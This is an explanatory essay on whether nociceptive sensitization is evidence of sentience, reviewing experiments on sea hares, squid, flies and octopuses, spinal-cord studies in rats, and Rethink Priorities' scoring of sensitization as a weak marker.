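# Nociceptive sensitization as a sign of sentience, and why it says little about AI systems

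## What nociceptive sensitization is and how it could count as evidence of sentience

Nociceptive sensitization is a lasting increase in neural or behavioral responsiveness after an event that damages tissue or threatens to. Sunburn is a familiar example: for a day or two, a warm shower hurts and the light touch of a shirt stings, though neither does any harm. Injured snails, squid and insects also respond more strongly to later stimuli, sometimes including stimuli they used to ignore. Researchers disagree about whether this is any evidence of sentience, the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. The same question arises for machines that behave this way.

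The sunburn case involves both nociception and pain, which people conflate in everyday speech. Nociception is the detection and processing of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to, with or without any feeling. Nociceptors are the sensory neurons that specialize in responding to such stimuli. Pain is an unpleasant experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage. That wording follows the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which widened its definition in 2020 to include experiences that resemble those of tissue damage. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) reprints the definition with its notes, including a warning against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. Each can occur without the other. People shift their posture in response to nociception without noticing, and amputees feel pain in a limb that no longer exists.

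Hyperalgesia is a stronger response than before to a stimulus that was already painful or noxious, such as a pinprick. Allodynia is a pain-like response to a stimulus that was previously harmless, such as the touch of a shirt or a warm shower. The neurobiologist Edgar Walters, known for work on the sea hare Aplysia (a large marine snail), applies both words to animals in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (2018). He uses "pain-like" to describe an animal's behavior, and grants that nobody can directly observe the feeling, if there is one, in a creature that does not speak.

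The opposite of sensitization is habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus shrinks, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* (2023) quotes, excludes responses that shrink only because the senses or muscles are fatigued. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, class habituation and sensitization as nonassociative learning, the most basic kind, because each changes the response to a single type of event. Associative learning links two or more events, as when someone who got sunburned at the beach connects the place with the burn and stays away the next summer. Someone who flinches when a shirt touches their sunburn hasn't learned to associate shirts with pain, and will put the shirt on without hesitation a week later.

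### Where the change occurs

Peripheral sensitization occurs at the sensory endings of nociceptors, which normally fire only in response to an intense stimulus. Damaged and inflamed tissue exposes these endings to chemicals that lower this threshold and increase the firing that a given stimulus produces. According to *Central Sensitization* (Latremoliere and Woolf, 2009), the effect stays at the site of injury, shows mainly as sensitivity to heat, and generally fades once the tissue has healed.

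Sunburn seems to cause mostly peripheral sensitization. Lopes and McMahon (2015), in *Ultraviolet Radiation on the Skin*, report that sensitivity to heat and pressure peaks 24 to 48 hours after exposure, with similar changes in people, rats and mice. In one rat experiment they review, the mechanical pain threshold of the exposed paw fell by up to 80%, and a drug that blocked the spinal receptors needed for central changes did not help. The University of Leeds' *Copine-6* describes a protein that helps a heat-detecting channel reach the surface of sensory neurons. Animals with less of this protein became less sensitive to heat, but not to cold or pressure. The peripheral mechanism is still unsettled, since *Ultraviolet-B sensitizes silent nociceptors and desensitizes C-touch fibers* reports clear sensitization in only one class of nociceptor in sunburnt pigs, the "silent" ones.

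In central sensitization, the same incoming signal comes to have a larger effect in the spinal cord and brain. This is usually compared to turning up the gain on an amplifier. A spinal neuron in the pain pathway receives many inputs that are too weak to make it fire, some of them from touch fibers. A sustained burst of nociceptor activity strengthens the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and weakens inhibition, so inputs that were once too weak now make the neuron fire.

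In 1983, Clifford Woolf published the first evidence that changes in the central nervous system can sustain sensitization. He recorded from the motor neurons that pull an animal's hind leg away from harm. At first, only a noxious stimulus to the foot activated them. After repeated burns, a light touch or a stimulus outside the injured area also activated them, and this lasted for several hours. Local anesthetic at the injury did not reverse the change, so the damaged skin was not sustaining it. Stimulating a nerve electrically for twenty seconds, strongly enough to activate nociceptors, produced a similar state that lasted tens of minutes.

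Evidence from humans bears more directly on feeling, because the subjects can report what they feel. *Central sensitization* (Woolf, 2010) describes a 1992 experiment in which Torebjörk and LaMotte stimulated single touch fibers in volunteers' nerves, and the volunteers felt a touch. The experimenters then injected capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot, and stimulated the same fibers again. This time the volunteers felt pain if the fiber served the tender skin around the injection. Numbing that skin did not remove the pain. The fiber carried the same signal as before, but the central nervous system responded to it differently.

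It is still unclear how much of a shirt's sting on sunburned skin comes from changes in the spinal cord or brain. The NIH's *Study identifies gene that makes gentle touch feel painful after injury* (2018) attributes the sting to changes there. In the research it describes, touch neurons in inflamed mice fired much as usual when an experimenter brushed the skin, which points to a change in the spinal cord or brain. But the human experiments used capsaicin cream, not sunburn, and Lopes and McMahon cite a direct comparison in which capsaicin made the surrounding skin tender and ultraviolet burns did not. Other groups did find tenderness around a burn, but Lopes and McMahon suspect that large burns and repeated testing produced it.

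Sensitization is site-specific if responsiveness increases at the injured place, and general if it increases across the whole body. These terms describe where on the body responsiveness increases, not which part of the nervous system changes, so site-specific sensitization need not be peripheral. Changes at central synapses can also make one injured spot more sensitive than the rest of the body.

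### Protection during recovery

The usual explanation for sensitization is that an injured animal is easier to injure again, so it benefits from reacting early while it heals. Latremoliere and Woolf describe a system that becomes "hyperalert" when the risk of further damage is high and returns to its baseline if no damage continues. Walters thinks that long-term sensitization probably protects animals through a long convalescence, and cites an experiment on squid and their predators as support. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025) proposes that pain also plays a role in defense against infection, which is compatible with these accounts.

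A low threshold produces many false alarms. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, argue that these are worth tolerating, like a smoke detector's false alarms, because too much pain often does far less harm than too little. The system can also malfunction, as in some chronic conditions where the sensitivity persists with no injury left to protect.

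Natural selection would favor quicker withdrawal in a wounded animal whether or not the wound hurt. Perhaps some animals withdraw more quickly because they feel pain, but we can't infer this from the usefulness of the behavior.

### The argument from human pain

The argument that sensitization is evidence of sentience starts with people, who usually report pain when sensitized, as Torebjörk and LaMotte's volunteers did. If sensitization comes with pain in the one species that can report it, it may come with pain in others. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, traces this form of inference to the philosopher Michael Tye, who calls it Newton's Principle: infer the same cause from the same effect, unless there is evidence that defeats the inference. Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, propose a similar rule. As York University quotes them,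 a behavior that humans and other animals share could count as evidence when the best explanation of it in humans involves conscious experience. In this literature, a marker is an observable feature that people take to raise the probability of sentience.

Dung writes about consciousness, meaning any subjective experience. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveyed the evidence on invertebrates in 2019, uses "sentience" in the same broad sense and calls the capacity for good or bad feeling "valenced experience". An animal could in principle have experiences without any of them being pleasant or unpleasant, so evidence that it has experiences is not necessarily evidence that it can feel good or bad.

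Common descent strengthens the analogy. Rats and mice inherited much the same nociceptive machinery as people, so it would be odd if such a similar response had an entirely different cause in them. This support is weaker for more distantly related animals. Molluscs, arthropods and the lineage that includes humans last shared an ancestor about 550 million years ago. Walters finds extensive overlap between the molecules involved in sensitization in Aplysia or fruit flies and those in mammalian pain pathways, but the sets that researchers have so far identified in Aplysia and in flies largely differ from each other. Dung asks for a more striking behavioral resemblance in animals this distantly related than in mammals.

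Immediate withdrawal from a noxious stimulus is very weak evidence of sentience, because it also occurs in patients in a vegetative state and in the legs of people whose spinal cord injury has left them unable to feel anything there. Sensitization outlasts the stimulus by hours, days or weeks, and Rethink Priorities holds that long-term responses are generally better evidence than acute ones. However, it made this point about limping and about guarding or licking a wound. A sensitized withdrawal may be only the old reflex with a lower threshold, and Woolf measured a withdrawal reflex in 1983. Persistence shows that the nervous system has kept some trace of the injury, but not that the animal feels pain.

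Some critics reject this kind of argument altogether. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, treats verbal report as the gold standard and distrusts "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". The IASP is less strict. One of its notes, reproduced in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025), states that inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal, though this does not make pain likely. In animals, researchers can record from single central neurons but get no verbal report. People can report what they feel, but *Assessing signs of central sensitization* (2024) points out that researchers have no non-invasive way to record from those neurons in people, and must infer the central change largely from what the subjects feel.

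Dung raises a more serious difficulty than general skepticism. Newton's Principle favors a single cause for the same behavior in humans and animals because one cause is simpler than two. But if the behavior sometimes occurs in humans without conscious experience, then it already has two causes in humans, and the animal might have only the unconscious one. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how closely sensitization is linked to feeling in humans.

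### How much a marker is worth

Dung's objection has a quantitative form. The likelihood ratio of a feature is how probable the feature is if the system is sentient, divided by how probable it is if the system is not. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of observing the feature:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how likely sentience seemed before the observation, and the posterior odds measure how likely it should seem afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

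As an invented example, suppose someone gives an animal a 10% chance of being sentient, and a certain feature is found in 95% of sentient creatures and 30% of non-sentient ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. If the animal has the feature, this person should multiply the odds of sentience by that ratio, which raises them from 1 to 9 to about 0.35 to 1, a probability of about 26%. Counts give the same result. Among 1,000 such animals, 95 of the 100 sentient ones and 270 of the 900 non-sentient ones would have the feature, and 95 out of 365 is 26%.

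If 80% of non-sentient creatures had the feature and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop to about 1.2, and the probability would rise only from 10% to about 12%. The feature would be nearly worthless as a marker, even though it would be as common among sentient creatures as before. Raising the 95% to 100% would increase the ratio only to 1.25. More examples of sentient animals that sensitize will therefore settle little, and it would help more to have a good estimate of how often sensitization occurs without any feeling.

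The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. With the more favorable ratio of 3.2, someone who began 90% confident that a rat is sentient would end near 97%, and someone who began at 1% for a snail would end near 3%. Both would have learned the same amount from the observation, but they would still disagree about as sharply as before.

The formula is also easy to misuse when an animal shows several features at once. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if each additional feature adds information beyond the others. Hyperalgesia and allodynia in the same wounded animal often come from a single change in its nervous system, and using a separate ratio for each would then count the same evidence twice.

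## What experiments on injured animals found

Researchers have studied nociceptive sensitization more closely in Aplysia than in any other invertebrate. Most of them were interested in memory, not pain, and used shocks as a convenient way to give the snail something to remember. Aplysia suited them because its neurons are large, tolerate long recordings, and vary so little between animals that researchers can find the same cell in each one. Its only shell is small and internal, so it defends itself by pulling in its soft parts, releasing ink and crawling away, all of which are easy to observe.

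### Shocks, cuts and lobster attacks

In a typical experiment, the researcher lightly touches the siphon, a fleshy spout on the animal's back, and times how long the animal keeps it withdrawn. The researcher then gives the animal an electric shock to the tail or side, and later repeats the touch. If the siphon now stays withdrawn longer, the animal is sensitized. Because the touch and the shock were in different places, the sensitization is general.

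According to Walters, a single shock sensitizes the animal for hours, and several shocks spaced over hours or days sensitize it for days or weeks. Laboratories still use both schedules. *Short-Term and Long-Term Sensitization Differentially Alters the Composition of an Anterograde Transport* compares animals given one round of shocks with animals given four rounds, half an hour apart. *Evidence of Active-Forgetting Mechanisms* uses a similar four-round schedule and reports a memory that is strong for several days and fades within a week in most animals.

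Sensitization is stronger and lasts longer at the injured site. Walters (1991), in *A Functional, Cellular, and Evolutionary Model of Nociceptive Plasticity in Aplysia*, describes experiments he published in 1987. He marked one spot on each side of an Aplysia's tail and tested both with a weak electrical stimulus while the animal moved freely. He then gave one of the spots 45 seconds of strong shocks. For a week or more, stimulating that spot produced a longer siphon withdrawal than stimulating the matching spot on the other side. The shocks were too brief to cause long-term general sensitization, so the animals had not just become more reactive overall.

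Recordings from nociceptors fit this result. One to three weeks after a deep cut or strong shock to the tail, nociceptors serving the skin next to the wound fired in response to a lighter press than before. Those serving distant skin had not changed.

The electric shocks given to sea hares (Aplysia) seem to be a fair substitute for an injury in the wild. They activate the same nociceptors as a hard pinch and trigger the same defenses as a pinch or a bite from a predatory sea slug. In a more natural test, researchers staged attacks by lobsters, which prey on Aplysia. The survivors showed both short-term and long-term sensitization.

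A noxious stimulus can sensitize Aplysia's withdrawal response, but it can also briefly suppress it, which is puzzling if the purpose is to make the animal more defensive. Walters hypothesizes that these changes serve different needs in overlapping phases after an injury. The animal first has to detect the injury, and a stronger response would help. It then has to escape, and pulling in the tail or siphon may get in the way. Afterwards it recuperates, and long-term sensitization would protect the wound.

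### What changes in the neurons

A noxious stimulus causes some of the animal's neurons to release serotonin. In the sensory neurons that drive withdrawal, serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a messenger molecule that activates an enzyme called protein kinase A (PKA). PKA reduces the flow of potassium out of the cell. This flow normally ends each nerve impulse and makes the next one harder to trigger, so reducing it makes the neuron fire more readily and each impulse last longer. A longer impulse releases more transmitter onto the motor neuron, which strengthens the synapse and therefore the withdrawal.

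If the shocks stop there, the change wears off. Repeated shocks make it last by altering gene expression. PKA and other signals activate CREB, a protein that switches genes on, and the sensory neuron makes new proteins and grows new synaptic contacts. Castellucci, Frost and colleagues found in *Cell and molecular analysis of long-term sensitization in Aplysia* that the connections from siphon sensory neurons to motor neurons were 2.2 times as large in animals with long-term sensitization as in controls.

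The same mechanism can explain why the injured spot becomes the most sensitive. Serotonin also affects sensory neurons that serve uninjured skin, but the neurons serving the injured spot are firing when it arrives. Firing lets calcium into the cell, which speeds up cAMP production, so serotonin affects these neurons more strongly and for longer.

Much of this also happens in neurons removed from the animal. Researchers can let sensory and motor neurons form synapses in a dish and apply serotonin repeatedly in place of a shock. The synapses strengthen and stay stronger for 24 to 48 hours or longer. Discoveries from this preparation helped Eric Kandel win a Nobel Prize in 2000. According to *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes*, the process in the dish is very similar to the one in the animal, and the original findings included the requirement for cAMP and CREB.

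A handful of Aplysia neurons in a dish reproduce the synaptic change seen in sensitization for a day or two, and few people think those neurons feel anything. The synaptic change alone is therefore poor evidence of feeling. But the cultured neurons reproduce only this part of sensitization, and a whole Aplysia has many other neurons that might matter.

Neurons can also become more excitable without serotonin. When researchers crushed the nerve to the tail in anesthetized Aplysia, the damaged nociceptors became more excitable after a day or two, and the change lasted up to 41 days. Cutting the fibers of isolated nociceptors in a dish had a similar effect.

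In an experiment published in 2018, researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of shocked Aplysia and injected it into animals that had never been shocked. The recipients became sensitized, as injured animals do, without being injured themselves. RNA from unshocked donors did not have this effect. The researchers took the RNA to be part of the stored memory. Walters is more cautious, because many kinds of cell could have produced it in response to the shock.

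The cellular account is incomplete. Many experiments test the animal with a light touch, which Walters thinks is too weak to activate the nociceptors that researchers usually record from. The stronger response to touch resembles allodynia and probably depends on more sensitive touch neurons. More excitable nociceptors would better explain something like hyperalgesia. After the lobster attacks, researchers found more excitable nociceptors but not the stronger synapses that are easy to produce in a dish.

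### Squid and their predators

Robyn Crook, Walters and their colleagues gave squid a fairly minor injury by cutting off the last third of one arm. For at least two days, the squid were quicker to jet away and release ink. Touching the opposite arm, the head or the body produced much the same increase in these responses as touching the injured arm, so most of the sensitization was general. The largest increase occurred when squid without blindfolds saw the experimenter's filament approaching, before it touched them.

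The nociceptors showed the same pattern. After the researchers crushed one fin, nociceptors in both fins responded to lighter pressure for at least 24 hours, and they also fired when nothing was touching them. Such spontaneous firing is common in mammals with persistent pain, but no one had previously reported it in an invertebrate's probable nociceptors. Firing on both sides of the body carries little information about where the wound is. Walters suggests that a squid may mainly need to know that it is injured and in a dangerous place.

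In 2014, Crook, Walters and two colleagues tested whether sensitization helps a squid survive. They cut the tip off one arm in some squid and gave others a sham procedure. In half of each group, they first injected the arm with a magnesium solution that temporarily blocked all neural activity there. The same treatment had kept nociceptors from becoming sensitized in the fin experiments. Six hours later, long after the block had worn off, each squid spent 30 minutes in a large tank with black sea bass, which eat squid. The table gives the proportion that died.

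| | No anesthetic | Anesthetic during the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | 55% | 81% |
| Sham procedure | 20% | 25% |

The anesthetic made little difference to uninjured squid, so it was probably not harmful in itself. Among injured squid, it raised deaths from 55% to 81%. The fish targeted injured squid, even though human observers could not tell them from uninjured ones. Sensitized squid were more likely to escape. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* adds that they began to flee while the predator was farther away and used defenses such as ink more. Injured squid without anesthetic still died far more often than uninjured ones, so sensitization only partly offset the harm from the wound.

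Walters calls this the first direct demonstration in any species that nociceptive sensitization is adaptive. The magnesium blocked every kind of neural signal in the arm, not only those from nociceptors. Sensitization is still the most likely explanation, given what the same block did in the fin.

The experiment leaves open whether the squid felt anything, since fleeing earlier would save some of them whether or not the wound hurt.

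### Flies and caterpillars

In 2009, Babcock and colleagues gave fruit fly larvae something like a sunburn by exposing them to ultraviolet light. The larvae then responded more strongly to noxious heat (hyperalgesia) and also responded to milder heat that they would normally ignore (allodynia). The researchers traced the allodynia to dying skin cells, which release a molecule that acts on the nociceptors and is related to a mammalian inflammatory signal. *Tachykinin acts upstream of autocrine Hedgehog signaling during nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila* describes later experiments in which about 70% of burned larvae responded to a normally harmless 38°C. The figure fell to about 20% when the researchers suppressed the gene for tachykinin, a signaling molecule in neurons.

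Adult flies show a slower change after losing a leg. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, put flies on a hot plate and counted their jumps. Healthy flies jumped about three times a minute at 42°C and rarely at 38°C. The researchers then amputated the right middle leg. The flies' jumping did not change for two days, but by the fifth day they jumped more at 38°C, and they still did after three weeks. They did not jump more than healthy flies at 42°C, so this was allodynia without hyperalgesia. They also did not walk faster, so general restlessness is an unlikely explanation.

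The cause was in the central nervous system. Injury killed about 40% of the neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, that release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits other neurons. When the researchers prevented these neurons from dying, the injured flies did not develop allodynia. They also produced allodynia in uninjured flies by genetically removing certain GABA receptors from the nociceptors, which weakened inhibition and made the flies jump at 38°C.

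Khuong and colleagues measured jumping and changes in neurons, though they describe their flies as having "chronic pain". They also found that the escape response to leg stimulation needed the brain, so it was more than a local reflex. That might make feeling slightly more plausible, although much of what a brain does involves no feeling.

Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026), in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, reproduced the main result, finding no extra jumping at 38°C one day after amputation and a clear increase after seven days. Astrocytes, support cells in the nervous system, showed a spike of calcium activity on the fourth day. Suppressing either of two genes that let calcium into these cells prevented both the extra jumping and most of the loss of GABA neurons. The flies still jumped at 42°C, so they had kept their ordinary response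 to noxious heat. The experiment adds a step to the mechanism but provides no more evidence about feeling than the earlier one.

Caterpillars of the moth *Manduca sexta* also become sensitized, so that a lighter touch triggers their defensive behavior. Researchers found heightened activity in the caterpillars' central nervous system but, according to Walters, no obvious sensitization of nociceptive responses in the periphery. In *Aplysia* and squid, by contrast, nociceptors become more sensitive near the skin.

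Similar behavior after an injury can thus come from quite different changes in the nervous system. This is a problem for Newton's Principle, because the behavior alone is weak evidence that a squid, a fly or a caterpillar has the mechanism that involves pain in humans.

### A test that goes beyond sensitization

In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues assess octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria for sentience, which do not include sensitization. They want behavioral evidence of capacities beyond reflexes. One criterion is that an injured animal values an anesthetic, which it can show by learning to prefer the place where it received relief.

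In a study published in 2021, Crook injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm of each octopus and confined the animal to a chamber with a distinctive wall pattern. Hours later, when the octopus could choose between two chambers, it avoided that one. Octopuses injected with only salt water did not come to avoid the chamber. In a second experiment, Crook numbed the arm with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, before confining the octopus to the other chamber. Octopuses that had received acid came to prefer the chamber where the arm was numb. Those that had not received acid developed no preference, so lidocaine was apparently not pleasant in itself.

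A lower threshold for withdrawal would not explain these choices, because nothing touched the arm during the test. The octopus had to connect a place with the state it had been in there, remember the connection, and act on it. In an earlier experiment, researchers crushed an arm of another species of octopus. The arm became more sensitive near the wound, and the animals held it in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Tending a wound like this is also more than a reflex with a lower threshold, but it does not show that the animal valued relief.

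*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) repeats a criticism by Schnell and colleagues that the lidocaine experiment lacked a control group of octopuses given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. The acid-treated octopuses had already spent time in the first chamber without lidocaine. They may have chosen the second chamber only to avoid the first, or because the effect of the acid was fading. The missing group would have shown how much of the preference was due to the lidocaine. The first experiment, on avoidance, does not depend on this control.

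Crook also recorded from nerves between the arms and the brain, after removing the brain. Acid produced more than 30 minutes of activity, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. Sinmez and colleagues point out that this shows a lasting signal from the arm, not conscious processing in the brain. It is still uncertain how best to relieve pain in octopuses, if they have it. In *Assessing local anesthesia in Octopus bimaculoides to provide analgesia*, Copio, Schulz and Ragsdale (2026) describe pain management in cephalopods as largely unstudied. They began their own trial of lidocaine and a longer-acting drug with a pilot on 49 animals.

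Even clear avoidance does not prove that an animal feels pain. Walters notes that a shock might cause an itch, or something like pins and needles, which an animal might also avoid. This possibility matters less for sentience than for pain, since an unpleasant itch is still a bad feeling. The harder question is whether the avoidance involves any feeling at all.

Walters thinks experiments can establish how a pain-like state motivates an animal, but not whether the animal consciously feels it. In Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, he doubts that anyone could prove that another organism, even another human, feels pain as we do. For other species, he says, the closest we can get is to find out which situations they try to avoid.

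## How Rethink Priorities scored sensitization, and the evidence that it needs no awareness

Walters doubts that anyone can prove an animal feels pain, but people who decide how to treat animals still need some idea of how likely it is. In 2019 Rethink Priorities published a table of evidence to help them. The table includes sensitization, but the researchers concluded that it is weak evidence about whether an animal feels anything.

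### The 2019 table

The table covers 53 features that might indicate valenced experience, in 18 kinds of organism. Twelve are invertebrates, including sea hares, fruit flies, crabs and octopuses. For comparison, the researchers added chickens, cows and humans, as well as three groups that few people think are conscious: plants, protists (mostly single-celled organisms) and prokaryotes such as bacteria.

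For each organism and feature, the researchers reviewed the literature and chose one of four bands: "likely no" (0 to 25%), "lean no" (25 to 50%), "lean yes" (50 to 75%) or "likely yes" (75 to 100%). The percentages express confidence that the organism has the feature, not that it is sentient. An animal could therefore get "likely yes" for a feature that the researchers considered nearly worthless as evidence of sentience. They entered "unknown" where they found no studies, and they found no evidence either way in 43.6% of the invertebrate cases.

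The researchers used the same bands to rate whether each feature can operate unconsciously in humans. If people can do something without being aware of it, seeing an animal do it is weaker evidence that the animal has experiences. Dung raises the same worry about Newton's Principle.

The learning features include sensitization, habituation and classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. The sensitization row covers all sensitization, whether or not an injury caused it.

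### The verdict and its grounds

In *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, Jason Schukraft explains how the team assessed each form of learning. He concludes that sensitization is probably not much evidence of valenced experience, because it is one of the most basic forms of learning and occurs in very simple organisms. His examples are *C. elegans*, a one-millimeter nematode worm with 302 neurons, and *Spirostomum*, a single-celled protist with no neurons.

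These examples suggest that sensitization is common among creatures that feel nothing, which lowers its likelihood ratio. This assumes that the worm and the protist feel nothing, which is easy to accept for *Spirostomum* but less certain for *C. elegans*. Rethink Priorities' later model gives *C. elegans* an average probability of sentience of about 7%.

The worm study that Schukraft cites is about odor avoidance, not injury. It supports a conclusion about sensitization in general, but someone could still argue that the changes after a wound are more closely tied to feeling. Evidence from the spinal cord is more relevant to that argument.

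Schukraft also describes the Aplysia experiments misleadingly. He writes that the researchers paired a shock to the tail with a touch to the siphon, which classical conditioning requires but sensitization does not. An animal that had learned to expect a shock after a touch would have done more than lower its threshold. The mistake doesn't affect the verdict, since Schukraft gives classical conditioning little weight too.

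Schukraft also discusses nociceptive sensitization under another feature, long-term changes in behavior to avoid noxious stimuli, which he considers better evidence. He argues that a reflex protects an animal at the moment of harm but usually leaves no lasting memory, whereas a painful experience tends to be memorable and can keep the animal away from similar situations. The table has one row for changes that last more than 24 hours and another for those that last more than 30 days. Sea hares clearly pass the first threshold and fall just short of the second.

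Schukraft then points out that nociceptive systems can themselves change through sensitization. If this can happen without conscious experience, a lasting change in an animal's defenses is weaker evidence that the original injury hurt.

How much weaker the evidence is depends on what the animal does. A lower threshold could explain why injured squid flee earlier, but not why Crook's octopuses avoided a chamber.

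Rethink Priorities' later project, *The Welfare Range Table*, covers more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. It is meant to help estimate how intense an animal's good and bad feelings can be, assuming it has them. Hyperalgesia is one of the traits, and the entry for bees is "unknown" because the reviewers found no studies. Including hyperalgesia is consistent with the 2019 verdict, because it could make pain worse in an animal that feels pain, even if it is poor evidence that the animal feels pain.

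### Sensitization without a connection to the brain

*The Path to Discovery of Windup and Central Sensitization* reports that in Woolf's 1983 experiment, the motor neurons' response grew over an hour or more, and eventually even stimulating the skin on the opposite side of the body produced a stronger response. Woolf measured the output of a reflex, not anything the animal felt.

*Neural Circuitry Polarization in the Spinal Dorsal Horn (SDH)* notes that withdrawal begins at the same intensity of stimulation as pain, which is a reason to treat the withdrawal reflex as a substitute for pain. In an intact nervous system, a more sensitive reflex may well accompany more pain. But this does not show that the reflex needs pain to become more sensitive.

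Experiments on rats with complete spinal cord injuries show that sensitization doesn't need awareness. In these animals, signals from the legs cannot reach the brain. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that when researchers stimulated one leg in a way the rat could not control, both legs became more sensitive to touch. Injecting capsaicin into the skin had the same effect. The increase in the unstimulated leg points to a change in the spinal cord and not just in the skin.

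Torebjörk and LaMotte also used capsaicin to make touch painful for their volunteers. The rats' spinal cords became comparably more sensitive without the brain. The rat result is much closer to the human case than a worm's avoidance of an odor, and it shows that even nociceptive sensitization with a central component does not depend on the brain feeling anything.

One could object that the isolated cord has feelings of its own. A person with a similar injury could not settle this by reporting no feeling in their legs, because the report would come from a brain cut off from that part of the cord. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) does not rule out conscious spinal cords, but thinks it would be credulous to infer consciousness from their ability to learn.

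Birch has a different experiment in mind, which Schukraft also cites. Allen, Grau and Meagher reported in 2009 that a rat's severed spinal cord can learn from shocks. Schukraft describes this as classical conditioning and Birch as learned avoidance. Neither is sensitization, so the result is a reason to discount those forms of learning as signs of sentience, but not direct evidence about sensitization. It does suggest that associative learning doesn't always need a brain.

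### Unconscious sometimes, but how often?

In its review of the human evidence, Rethink Priorities lists sensitization among the features most likely to occur unconsciously, along with habituation, classical conditioning and most immediate reactions to noxious stimuli. Rethink Priorities suggests that natural selection made such responses fast, and that they therefore bypass the systems people use to choose their actions.

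This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers' two criteria for an unconscious process were that people do not claim they intended it and that they may not be aware of it. The responses in this group all meet the first criterion, but according to the review, they "may or may not" meet the second. People can respond automatically and still feel pain. Schukraft gives the example of dental patients who, near the end of a painful procedure, flinch from a light touch to the gums without deciding to.

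More direct human evidence would come from someone with a complete spinal cord injury whose leg withdrew more readily from touch after a noxious stimulus, and who reported feeling neither the stimulus nor the touch. For now, the rats are better evidence that sensitization can occur without feeling than anything in the review of humans.

Rethink Priorities raises an objection to its own test: a process that can run unconsciously may still usually run consciously. For example, sleepwalkers sometimes find their way around a house, but most people who do so are awake. The organization quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who compares such findings to hot-wiring a car, which shows that an engine can start without a key but not that keys are useless. It also warns that a process that is unconscious in humans might be conscious in an animal with different needs.

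The objection holds for people. If a stranger's sunburned shoulder is tender, we can reasonably assume it hurts, since tenderness and pain usually go together in humans. But we already know that the stranger is sentient, and we don't know whether a snail is. We can learn little about how often sensitization occurs in creatures without feeling from the fact that it usually hurts in humans. The isolated spinal cord and *Spirostomum* are more informative, since both suggest that an animal without feeling could easily have evolved sensitization.

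### Looking for what consciousness improves

Birch responds to this problem by looking for a cluster of abilities that, under his "facilitation hypothesis," are easier when one perceives a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously. He thinks no single behavior can settle the question, because a critic can always say that the behavior is possible without consciousness.

One of Birch's candidates is trace conditioning. In experiments by Clark and Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air at the eye a second later. They learned to associate the two only if they were aware of how they were related. When the tone and the puff overlapped, even distracted subjects unaware of the relation could learn the association. Some critics dispute this last finding and argue that all associative learning in humans requires awareness. Birch replies that this would not threaten the finding about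 trace conditioning.

Another candidate is the ability to quickly unlearn a rule when it reverses. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, and later reversed the relation. Subjects who consciously saw the arrows adjusted within 100 trials. For other subjects, the researchers masked the arrows so that the brain processed them without awareness, and these subjects did not adjust. Birch also suggests learning to link stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, though he considers the human evidence inconclusive.

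Even if researchers found these abilities in bees, he would still need to know whether masking stimuli made the abilities disappear together while simpler learning continued. That pattern would be harder to explain without consciousness than any one ability on its own.

Sensitization is not one of Birch's candidates. It could become one only if it worked better when an animal felt the injury. The rats with spinal cord injuries show that sensitization can occur without the brain, but not whether feeling would have strengthened it. Schnell and colleagues assess octopuses using criteria that Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics published in 2021. Associative learning about noxious stimuli counts as evidence under those criteria, but sensitization does not.

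### How the scores became probabilities

Rethink Priorities later turned its table into a model that estimates the probability of sentience. Laura Duffy describes the procedure in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. In each of 10,000 runs, a program picks a random probability for each feature from the band the reviewers chose, and uses it to determine whether the animal has that feature. It then adds up the animal's features and calculates a similar total for the features that sometimes operate unconsciously in humans.

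The animal's probability of sentience goes up if its total is higher than the total for unconscious human processes, goes down if its total is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal. A feature like sensitization tends to add to both totals, so it does little to distinguish the animal from an unconscious process. An animal with many simple reactions and few other features could therefore end up with a lower probability than it started with.

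Duffy limits the size of these changes with an exponent of ¼. She calls this choice somewhat arbitrary and says ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified. The table shows the average probabilities for some of the organisms before and after the update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Octopuses | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Fruit flies | 0.425 | 0.451 |
| Sea hares | 0.16 | 0.128 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.078 | 0.068 |

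The sea hare's average fell by a fifth, but sensitization alone cannot explain the drop because the total combines many features. These figures also come from a version of the model that includes only features the team was confident matter for sentience, and given Schukraft's verdict, sensitization may not be one of them.

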